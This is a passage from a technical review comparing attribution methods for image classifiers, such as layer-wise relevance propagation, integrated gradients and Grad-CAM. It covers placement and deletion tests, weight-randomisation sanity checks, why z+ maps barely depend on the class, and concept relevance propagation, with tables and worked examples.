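| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

LRP was also ahead on harder questions, which involve comparisons or spatial relations. On the strictest masks for these questions, its mass accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients.

Much of LRP's lead comes from small targets. Its lead over the plain gradient shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09 for targets of more than 1,000 pixels. Small targets also explain part of Grad-CAM's poor result, because one cell of its 7 × 7 grid covers about 330 pixels, while the average target has only 428. On large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's.

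Integrated gradients puts slightly more of its total attribution on objects than LRP does, but more often on the wrong object. Its low scores for the background depend on the baseline. The best baseline was the average colour of the training images, which is close to the grey of the surface. Background pixels then differ little from the baseline, so they get scores near zero whatever their gradients are. With a black baseline, the mass accuracy of integrated gradients falls from 0.71 to 0.27. Gradient × input did not have low background scores for this reason, because the grey surface had values well above zero. Arras and colleagues expect that subtracting the average colour from the images would have improved the result for gradient × input.

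The choice of rule matters just as much for LRP. Arras and colleagues report that using the ε rule in every layer "performed very poorly", which is unsurprising because with ε = 0.001 it is almost the same as gradient × input. The table shows each method with the variant and colour pooling that scored best against the correct answers. Someone explaining an ordinary network has no correct answers to tune with and may choose worse settings.

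### Placement inside object boxes

In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested composites on real photographs. Their composites used the basic rule or a small ε in the dense layers at the top and the αβ rule in the convolutions. Some versions used the flat rule at the input. They measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object.

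They ran CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, which often show several kinds of object, and the deeper VGG-16 on 50,000 images from ImageNet, each labelled with one class. In the table, "small" means that the box covers at most a quarter of the image.

| Method | Pascal VOC, all | Pascal VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
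| Composite, α = 1 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Basic rule | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| α1β0 in every layer | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Even map | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

The composites did best for small objects in both datasets. But for ImageNet as a whole, guided backpropagation matched the best composite and beat the one with α = 1. Attributions easily fall inside a box that fills most of the image, so the figures for small boxes are more informative.

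The basic rule did fairly well on CaffeNet but came last among the real methods on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering, since VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet has 13. The images also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

On Pascal VOC, α1β0 did worse than the basic rule. This seems to contradict Arras and colleagues, who found α1β0 the best rule for every hidden layer. The task probably explains the difference. In an ordinary classifier, most layers detect the same features whichever class the user wants to explain, so a rule that follows only positive contributions tends to mark every object in the picture, for example the dog as well as the cat. In the question-answering network, the question changes the activations, which helps select the object before LRP begins.

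Kohlbrenner and colleagues did not test integrated gradients or Grad-CAM. Wojciech Samek, who helped invent LRP, co-authored both their paper and the one by Arras and colleagues, so tests by other groups are a useful check.

### Grids of images

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, ran such a check by combining four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and explaining the score for one of the classes. They measured the share of positive attribution in the correct quarter, so a map that spreads attribution evenly gets 0.25. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method for VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

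At the pixels, positive scores from the other backpropagation methods were almost as likely to fall in a wrong quarter as in the right one. LRP placed its scores well with ε = 0.25 in the dense layers, z+ in the convolutions and the bounded-pixel rule at the input. This supports the claim that LRP maps are better placed, but again only for some rules. When Rao and colleagues replaced z+ with the γ rule, LRP placed its scores poorly at the pixels for γ values up to 0.01, but well at 0.1 and 0.25.

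Rao and colleagues also compared methods at the same layer, because Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few layers, which is an easier task. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient × input did about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of LRP's advantage arises between that layer and the pixels. They suggest that with z+ or a large γ, the signs of the scores at that layer persist through the layers below. If those scores are positive mainly in the correct quarter, the pixel scores will be too.

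This makes the result weaker evidence of exactness. The map's good placement may come from a coarse layer, and the map may leave out negative evidence from the layers in between. The measure counts only positive scores, so it doesn't penalize LRP for the omission.

### Single pixels or whole features?

Integrated gradients is arguably finer-grained than LRP, because it uses the true derivatives for each pixel, whereas many LRP composites deliberately spread relevance over groups of pixels in the early layers. Users can choose how coarse an LRP map should be. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) showed that resolution depends on the layer at which the usual decomposition stops. Kohlbrenner and colleagues produced a similar effect by applying the flat rule to more of the lower layers. Without that rule, the map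 for a tiger cat showed the pattern of the fur. With it in the first three convolutional layers, the map showed larger features, and with it in all the convolutional layers, only the general region of the cat.

Some users advise against reading LRP maps pixel by pixel. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020) uses α1β0 to explain a network that estimates radar images from satellite data. It recommends looking only at overall trends, because LRP relies on approximations and because its inventors designed it for classification, whereas this network predicts a quantity.

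But a finer map is useful only if its individual scores are informative. Rao and colleagues blurred the integrated gradients maps of their 448-pixel-wide image grids with a filter up to 257 pixels wide. On VGG-19, the blurred maps placed more of their positive scores in the correct quarter of the grid than Grad-CAM did at the last convolutional layer. The unblurred maps therefore contained good information about regions, even though single pixels were too noisy to show it. Blurring gradient × input maps also helped on VGG-19, but not on networks with batch normalisation.

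LRP with z+ or a large γ does some of this averaging during the backward pass, and blurring does it afterwards. Blurring is easier to understand, and the user keeps both the fine map and the smooth one. Blurring also shows that integrated gradients does poorly in some placement tests because single pixels are noisy, not because its maps miss the object.

### Newer networks and rules

According to Klein and colleagues, rankings of attribution methods usually carry over between datasets or networks of the same general kind. LRP is one of the exceptions, because its ranking differs considerably between convolutional networks and transformers. Its good results on CaffeNet, VGG and ResNet are therefore weak evidence about newer networks, many of which are transformers.

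Newer rules may also place relevance better than those in the older tests. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* proposes a rule that avoids division by values near zero and has no parameters to set. In the paper's comparison with earlier LRP methods, the new rule's highest scores seemed more focused on the object, with fewer stray pixels near its boundary. This suggests the earlier rules were imprecise at object edges, but it doesn't show how the new rule compares with integrated gradients.

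The older studies are hard to combine because their procedures differ. Arras and colleagues pooled scores across the colour channels in whichever way worked best for each method, while Rao and colleagues summed them for every method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) instead applies 13 attribution methods to 8 networks under the same conditions. All methods explain the predicted class for the same 1,000 photographs, which have pixel-level object masks, and all maps are normalised in the same way.

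### What placement tests miss

Attribution outside the mask is not always a mistake. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise an object's shape. They therefore checked questions about colour separately, because the network can answer those only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 for these questions and 0.85 for all simple questions, so shadows probably had little effect on the main result.

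In photographs, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the rest of the image with average colours. Covering the object lowered the class score more on average, especially for small objects. This supports using object boxes to compare methods over thousands of images, but it can't show that the network ignored the background in any particular image. Image grids have a similar problem. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, features of one dog may increase the score for the other breed, so attribution in the "wrong" quarter may be correct.

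A pixel can also matter only because it cancels noise. Suppose a network measures the brightness of a lamp in daylight. Pixel x1 shows the lamp plus daylight, 1 + 3 = 4, and pixel x2 shows only daylight, 3. The score x1 − x2 = 1 is the lamp's brightness. Pixel x2 contains no information about the lamp, but without it the network could not remove the daylight from x1.

The basic rule, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black baseline all give (4, −3), while the z+ rule gives (1, 0). If the mask contains only the lamp and the program squares the scores before pooling, the z+ map has a mass accuracy of 1 and the others have 16/25 = 0.64. The z+ map is therefore better placed by this measure, but it leaves out x2, which affects the network's output. Setting x2 to 0 would raise that output from 1 to 4.

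Cancellation can also cause the z+ rule to give relevance to pixels that have no influence. Rao and colleagues showed this with a network in which each quarter of the grid has its own classifier and cannot affect the scores of the other three. They added two units that sum the activations from the three irrelevant quarters, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. Both units feed into the remaining quarter's classifier and cancel there, so the network's output stays the same.

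If the relevant quarter contributes 1 and the two new units contribute 5 and −5, the z+ rule ignores the −5 and gives 5/6 of the relevance to the irrelevant quarters. In the VGG-19 experiment, nearly all of the relevance went to those quarters. The gradient with respect to them is zero, so gradient × input and integrated gradients correctly give them a score of zero. Rao and colleagues built this network to expose the problem, and a trained network is unlikely to contain such an exact cancellation. But the example shows that good placement in ordinary tests doesn't guarantee that the highlighted pixels affected the output.

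## Do the maps reflect what the model computes?

In the network that Rao and colleagues built, z+ maps gave most of the relevance to pixels that had no influence on the output. To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, researchers change either the image or the network. In deletion tests, they remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the class score falls. In randomisation tests, they replace the network's weights with random numbers and check whether the map changes.

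### Pixel flipping step by step

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* extended pixel flipping from pixels that are either on or off to patches of colour photographs:

1. Compute a map for the class the network predicts, and divide the image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels.
2. Sort the patches by their scores, highest first.
3. Replace the pixels of the first patch with random values and record the class score.
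4. Continue with the next patch, leaving the earlier ones altered. After 100 patches, 15.7% of the image is gone.

The result is the average fall in the score over all steps, called the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of patches replaced. The program then averages this over all images. A larger AOPC means the score fell faster, so the map ranked the important patches higher.

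The test can give two maps the same result even when an input has a positive score in one and a negative score in the other. This happens to x1 in the three-input network with the input (2, 1, 1), if removing an input means setting it to 0. The basic rule's scores, (−2, 5, 1), give the removal order x2, x3, x1, which takes the output from 4 to 1, 2 and 0. The AOPC is (0 + 3 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.25. The z+ scores, (1.33, 2, 0.67), give the order x2, x1, x3, but the outputs and the AOPC are the same. Removing each input separately does distinguish the maps. The output falls by −2, 3 and 1 for x1, x2 and x3, and these values have a rank correlation of 1 with the basic rule's scores but only 0.5 with the z+ scores.

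The 2015 experiment repeated every test ten times with new random values. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three photo collections, followed by deconvolution. The ε rule did slightly better than the αβ rule. On one collection, removing patches in the plain gradient's order lowered the score less than removing them in random order.

That comparison did not include integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, tested both on 1,000 photographs with three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with patches from a blurred copy of the image. Replacing the patches scored highest by guided backpropagation or by several versions of LRP lowered the class probability much faster than replacing those scored highest by the gradient, gradient × input or integrated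 gradients.

Several inventors of LRP co-authored both papers, and other groups have found less of an advantage. Qiu and colleagues ran two tests on VGG-16 with 2,000 photographs. In the deletion test, they replaced 448 pixels at a time with blurred ones and measured the area under the class-probability curve, where a smaller area is better. In the insertion test, they started from the blurred image and restored the pixels, so a larger area is better.

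| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| FG-CAM (with Grad-CAM) | 0.087 | 0.608 |
| LayerCAM, 14 × 14 grid | 0.100 | 0.566 |
| LRP, z+ with bounded-pixel rule | 0.100 | 0.553 |
| Grad-CAM, 14 × 14 grid | 0.154 | 0.439 |

FG-CAM is their own method, but LayerCAM, which is not, did as well as LRP with a much coarser map. The Grad-CAM figures come from an earlier layer than users normally choose, so they understate how well Grad-CAM can do. In the 2024 benchmark by Klein and colleagues, LRP ranked near the bottom on most faithfulness metrics for images. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

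### What replaces the removed pixels

The results conflict partly because a pixel can't be absent, so every deletion test has to replace it with some value. If the replacement for each input in the three-input network is 1 instead of 0, removing x2 or x3 has no effect, because both are already 1. Removing x1 raises the output from 4 to 5. Input x2 was the most important when the replacement was 0, but now it appears not to matter.

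Blurring causes a different problem. It preserves an image's colours but destroys its edges and fine texture, so a test that uses blurred patches may favour maps that highlight edges, such as those from guided backpropagation, even if the edges have little to do with the class. Running the same test on an edge detector's output would show how large this effect is.

The altered image may also be unlike anything in the training data. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided each image into 16 patches and removed the one whose loss did the most damage. This lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76% to 42%. After they fine-tuned the network on images with missing patches, its accuracy fell only from 77% to 54%. About a third of the original fall may therefore have come from the network's unfamiliarity with such images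 rather than from the lost information.

An earlier solution, ROAR, retrains the network after each round of deletions. This produces a different network for each attribution method, so the methods no longer explain the same network. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, because a bird-shaped hole shows that the image contained a bird. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random baseline under ROAR.

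Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems by fine-tuning one network for all methods. They blank out one random patch in half of the training images, so the patch's position carries no information about the class. They then remove each of the 16 patches of a test image in turn and record how far the class score falls. They rate each method by the rank correlation between these falls and the summed attributions of the patches, averaged over the images.

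The table compares this test with three others. Higher scores are better in all of them, but scores in different columns are not comparable. The FunnyBirds test removes whole parts, such as the beak, from a set of artificial birds.

| Method | Gradual deletion | One patch, original network | One patch, fine-tuned network | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.545 |
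| Gradient, unsigned | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.517 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Integrated gradients, uniform baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |

Grad-CAM does far better than integrated gradients in gradual deletion, the usual form of pixel flipping, but integrated gradients does slightly better once the network has been fine-tuned on images with missing patches. The test with fine-tuning also depends much less on what replaces the missing patches. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with random or blurred patches instead of blank ones, the ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.99 or 0.96 with the original ranking.

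Another weakness of gradual deletion is that the map describes the original image, but the images being tested soon differ greatly from it. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the maps after every deletion, signed gradient × input and both versions of integrated gradients went from poor results to the best.

The fine-tuned test has its own drawback, because the maps explain a slightly different network from the original. The probabilities that the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

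Hesse and colleagues' result for gradient × input also applies to LRP's basic rule, which gives the same map on a ResNet, but they did not test guided backpropagation or most LRP rules. A correlation of 0.07 means that the map gives almost no information about which patches matter. The best method that works with any network reached only 0.255. BagNet-33, which classifies images by adding up evidence from small patches, reached 0.797 with its built-in explanations, so the test's difficulty alone does not explain the low scores.

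Researchers still use deletion and insertion tests with an ordinary network. *Less is More* (2025) uses both to compare explanations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The rankings still depend partly on the replacement value.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a trained network's map for an image, replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, and computed the map for the same image again. They repeated this, moving down one layer at a time until no trained weights remained. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the original, the original can't be showing what the trained network learned.

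On Inception v3 and several smaller networks, the methods gave three kinds of result:

- Maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed.
- Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, so these methods failed.
- Maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had random weights, but their signs changed. The rank correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

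The outline remains because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Someone who looks only at the size of the scores could therefore mistake a map from a random network for a real explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for its training images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

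Sixt and colleagues later found an error in the guided backpropagation code that Adebayo and colleagues had used. The error kept the maps the same even when early layers were randomized. After the correction, the maps did not change when the last layer was randomized, so the method still fails. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that maps change when weights are randomized if the method leaves the gradient unmodified, and found that DeepLIFT's maps also change.

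### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues object that a map can pass the test by being noisy. The test often compares maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. One factor in its formula is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, σ_AB is about 0 and so is the index. A method that ignores the network and produces random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect result. This gives methods with shattered gradients an unfair advantage over methods with smooth maps.

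Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution under random weights is at most about 3%. Skip connections preserve even more of the map. When one late layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP maps barely changed.

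How much a map changes is therefore a poor way to rank methods. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a pass/fail check of whether randomizing the weights changes the map at all.

One of their experiments also supports the critics of LRP. It compared the map for a class score with a map for the summed activations of layer 12 of VGG-16, which does not depend on a chosen class. The two maps had much in common. This helps to explain why LRP maps survive randomisation, but it also suggests that much of an LRP map shows what the middle layers respond to, regardless of the class being explained.

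*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how far the results depend on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so both passed. A method can therefore fail on ordinary photographs partly because its maps highlight the only object in the picture whether or not the network is trained.

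Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in two ways. Smooth MPRT averages maps over several noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Efficient MPRT measures the entropy of each map and checks whether it rises once all the weights are random, instead of comparing the maps with each other. Hedström et al. report that both versions are more reliable than the original. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) adds that taking absolute values discards the signs, and that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test.

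A rise in entropy shows that the map depends on the trained weights, but not that it depends on the chosen class. A method that always highlighted the most prominent object could pass Efficient MPRT and still give the same map for "cat" and "dog".

Quantus now lets users randomise a model's layers from the top down, from the bottom up or one at a time, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports all three. Randomising from the bottom up removes the strong activations that Binder and colleagues identified as the main reason maps stay the same.

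### Why z+ maps hardly depend on the class

Sixt and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for LRP's failures. Under the z+ rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of shares, in which each column lists the shares that one unit passes down. The shares are never negative, and each column adds up to 1. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and every layer has two units with these shares:

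| | From the "cat" unit | From the "dog" unit |
|---|---|---|
| To the left unit | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| To the right unit | 0.1 | 0.8 |

After one layer, 90% of the relevance for "cat" is on the left, compared with 20% of the relevance for "dog". If the next layer has the same shares, the proportion on the left becomes 0.9·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.83 for "cat" and 0.9·0.2 + 0.2·0.8 = 0.34 for "dog". The two-layer product is therefore

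| | From the "cat" unit | From the "dog" unit |
|---|---|---|
| To the left unit | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| To the right unit | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Its columns are already more alike, and they continue to converge:

| Layers | "Cat" relevance on the left | "Dog" relevance on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 83% | 34% |
| 4 | 75% | 51% |
| 10 | 68% | 65% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 66.6% |

The columns converge because each new column is a weighted average of the old ones. When all columns are multiples of a single vector, the matrix has rank one. The backward pass then gives the same pattern for every class. The class score only determines the map's total, which normalising the map removes.

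Negative shares can separate the columns again. If the ten-layer results, (0.68, 0.32) and (0.65, 0.35), pass through a layer whose two units have the shares (2, −1) and (−1, 2), they become (1.04, −0.04) and (0.95, 0.05). The difference between them triples, and the second score is now negative for one class and positive for the other.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit in which no two columns are orthogonal. Two columns are orthogonal when the units they represent share no inputs. Real networks have a finite number of layers with different matrices, so the theorem doesn't show how close their matrix products get to rank one.

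They therefore measured this on 200 images with a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. At a late layer, they replaced the relevance with two unrelated random vectors, passed both back through the earlier layers, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they have the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost every modified backpropagation method, including deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP with α = 2, β = 1. For LRP with α = 1, β = 0, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

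Two of these methods escaped:

- LRP's basic rule escaped because it gives the same scores as gradient × input, and the true gradient doesn't converge in this way.
- DeepLIFT escaped because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the mixing of signs makes the difference.

LRP with α = 5, β = 4 converged less on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50. Negative shares are therefore necessary to prevent convergence, but not always enough. Sixt and colleagues note that large values of α and β also make the maps noisy. The theorem does not cover the γ rule, which keeps some negative shares, and Sixt and colleagues did not test it.

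They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. For the methods that converged, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. The objections of Binder and colleagues are weaker here, because the network keeps its trained weights and noise can only lower the similarity. Two classes may share some evidence, but a map that is almost identical for a Persian cat and a spaniel can't explain why the network preferred one to the other.

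### Using z+ in only some layers

Composites avoid part of the problem by using the basic rule in the dense layers at the top. Sixt and colleagues tested two composites from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, with α = 1 and α = 2 in the convolutions. On VGG-16, which has several dense layers, the maps changed when the weights were random. But convergence began as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutions. The class could still strengthen or weaken a region of the map, but it could no longer change which details stood out within it.

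The maps preserve the region because a convolution passes relevance only to nearby positions. If each filter covers a single position, relevance never mixes between positions, and convergence happens separately at each one. Larger filters gradually mix relevance across positions.

This agrees with the results of Rao and colleagues, who found that z+ composites put their scores in the correct quarter of an image grid and traced much of this success to the last convolutional layer. Like a Grad-CAM map, a z+ composite map can show which object the network used. Its fine detail is weak evidence about which parts of the object mattered, because it would look much the same for another class.

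The composites did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. This network has only one dense layer, and average pooling passes the same gradient to every position of the 7 × 7 grid below it. A few convolutions are enough to mix the positions on such a small grid.

### Contrastive LRP

Another remedy is to subtract the part of the map that all classes share. Contrastive LRP (CLRP) makes one z+ map for the chosen class and one for all the other classes together, scales each to the same total, and subtracts:

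R = max(0, R_class − R_others)

In the ten-layer example, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map gives (0.68, 0.32) − (0.65, 0.35) = (0.03, −0.03), so only the left side keeps a positive score. The result is correct, but it comes from a small difference between the two maps. Sixt and colleagues conclude that CLRP makes the map more sensitive to the class without solving the convergence problem.

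Subtraction can also delete parts of the target object. Suppose the "cat" map gives 0.6 to the body, 0.3 to the ears and 0.1 to the background, while the map for the other classes gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The differences are −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, so the contrastive map shows only the ears, although the body contributed twice as much to the "cat" score.

Qiu and colleagues found that this happens often in practice, both with CLRP and with SGLRP, a variant that starts from the gradient of the softmax probability. SGLRP sometimes gave negative scores to the entire target object. Both variants put more of their attribution inside the object's box than ordinary LRP did, but they did worse in the deletion test:

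| Method | Share inside the box | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ with bounded-pixel rule | 0.48 | 0.100 | 0.553 |
| CLRP | 0.60 | 0.192 | 0.567 |
| SGLRP | 0.52 | 0.223 | 0.517 |

Contrastive maps are meant to show why the network output "cat" rather than something else, which could justify leaving out features common to many animals. But if they identified what set the target apart, removing their top pixels should have quickly lowered the softmax probability that Qiu and colleagues recorded, since it also depends on the scores of the other classes. CLRP's slightly better insertion result shows that its maps contain useful information, but they omit too much to replace the ordinary map.

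### Why a map can pass one test and fail another

LRP and guided backpropagation can do well in deletion tests even though their maps hardly change with the class being explained, because most of these tests use photographs with one main object. A map that marks whatever activates the network strongly will usually mark that object, and covering the object lowers the score of its class. The same map would be misleading for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but single-object tests don't include such photographs.

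A good deletion result therefore supports using LRP to find the region a network relied on, but not to explain its choice between two classes. Users can check class sensitivity by computing a second map for a competing class. If the two maps are nearly the same after normalisation, neither explains the choice.

This may not matter for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are informative and the image contains no competing object. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that modified backpropagation methods have exposed networks that relied on misleading cues. It proposes reading their maps as a picture of the information the network used, not as a score for each input. This reading fits the evidence better, but it means giving up the claim that made LRP attractive,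 that each pixel's score is its share of the output.

Methods that respond to the class may still be inaccurate. Gradient × input passes the randomisation test if the user keeps the signs, but it did poorly in the fine-tuned test by Hesse and colleagues.

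## How is a concept explanation built on a backward pass?

An attribution map may show that a bird's head mattered, but not whether the network used the colour of the eye, its shape or the red stripe beside it. Concept explanations try to separate these features by interrupting the backward pass at a layer whose channels or directions represent concepts. The upper pass runs from the output to this layer and determines how much each concept counts. The lower pass then continues to the pixels, which determines where in the image the explanation shows each concept.

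Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, write the two passes as

(R_k) = E(y, h)

(R_pk) = E(R_k, x)

Here E(a, b) means "attribute a to b", y is the output, h is the list of concepts and x is the image. R_k is the score of concept k, and R_pk is the joint score of pixel p and concept k. If both passes conserve relevance, the joint scores of all pixels and concepts add up to the output.

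The two passes can use different methods. FG-CAM, for example, uses Grad-CAM for the upper pass and LRP for the lower one. A reason for choosing LRP in one pass may therefore not apply to the other. Pixel-exact maps are an advantage only in the lower pass, while the method for the upper pass must rank the concepts correctly.

### The worked network, split by concept

Suppose the two hidden units of the three-input network, h1 and h2, are concepts. For the input (2, 1, 1), LRP divides the output of 4 equally between them, so each concept receives a relevance of 2. The table shows how different rules in the lower pass distribute these amounts over the inputs x1, x2 and x3.

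| Rule in the lower pass | Map through h1 | Map through h2 | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2, 1, −1 | −4, 4, 2 | −2, 5, 1 |
| z+ | 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 0, 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 2, 0.67 |
| γ = 1 | 1.6, 0.8, −0.4 | −1, 2, 1 | 0.6, 2.8, 0.6 |
| ε = 1 | 1.33, 0.67, −0.67 | −2, 2, 1 | −0.67, 2.67, 0.33 |

Each concept has a relevance of 2 under both the basic rule and z+, so the rules differ only in how they distribute that relevance over the inputs. The basic rule gives x1 a score of −4 in the map for h2, because x1 lowers that unit's activation, while z+ gives it 0. The separate maps also show where the scores in the full map come from. Under the basic rule, x1's score of −2 is the sum of +2 through h1 and −4 through h2.

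With ε = 1, the pixel scores in the two concept maps add up to only 1.33 and 1, although each concept has a relevance of 2 in the concept layer. Adding up a concept's relevance in that layer therefore measures its importance better than adding up its pixel scores.

In the next table, the lower pass stays fixed and the upper one changes. The last column is for the variant of the network where h2 has an output weight of −0.5 and therefore lowers the class score.

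| Method in the upper pass | h1 and h2, original network | h1 and h2, negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, or gradient × activation | 2, 2 | 2, −0.5 |
| z+ | 2, 2 | 1.5, 0 |
| Gradient alone | 1, 2 | 1, −0.5 |
| Activation alone | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

With z+ in the upper pass, h2 disappears from the explanation in the second network, although it counts against the class. In the original network, the more important concept by gradient is not the more important one by activation. These differences don't change the pattern of either concept map, because LRP's shares depend on activations and weights, not on how much relevance arrives. Doubling a unit's relevance therefore doubles every value in its map.

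### Concept Relevance Propagation

The best-known method of this kind, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), comes from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. It treats every channel of a layer as a concept and adds a mask to LRP:

R_i←j(x | θ ∪ θ_l) = (z_ij / z_j) · Σ_{c∈θ_l} δ_jc · R_j(x | θ)

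The set θ contains the conditions from the layers above, starting with the class, and θ_l contains the chosen channels in layer l. The factor δ_jc is 1 if unit j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise. The formula uses the basic rule, but the mask works with any composite. In practice the method has four steps:

1. Run LRP from the class score down to the concept layer.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions and rank the channels by the result.
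3. Pick a channel and set the relevance of all other channels in that layer to 0.
4. Continue with LRP to the pixels, which gives the concept-conditional map.

If the user picks several channels in one layer, the resulting map is the sum of their individual maps. If the user picks channels in two different layers, the map keeps only the relevance that passed through the chosen channels in both. The backward pass from the output to a chosen layer needs to run only once, but each additional concept needs another pass from that layer to the input.

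The maps of all channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. CRP therefore divides that map's relevance among the channels, and any error in the LRP rules remains in the concept maps. The error may even be more visible there, because large positive and negative scores from different channels can cancel when the maps are added.

Splitting the map by concept can correct a false impression of what mattered most. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, the ordinary map for "dog" is strongest around the eye because the relevance of the concepts "eye" and "snout" is concentrated in that small area. The concept "fur" has more total relevance than "eye", but it is spread over the whole animal, so no single pixel stands out. Similarly, the ordinary map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, highlights the head, but the most relevant channel responds to the dotted plumage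 on the body.

The sum over positions can also cover just one region, such as the bird's head. Achtibat and colleagues use this to draw a "concept atlas", which labels each region of the image with its most relevant concept. The labels depend on both passes, because a concept can dominate a region only if the upper pass gives it enough relevance and the lower pass assigns that relevance to the region.

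The upper pass also sets the rough location of a concept, because a channel has a separate relevance score at every position of its grid. If a fur channel is active on both a cat and a rug but the layers above use only its activation on the cat, the upper pass gives the channel no relevance on the rug. The lower pass then adds detail by distributing relevance only over the pixels that feed the remaining positions.

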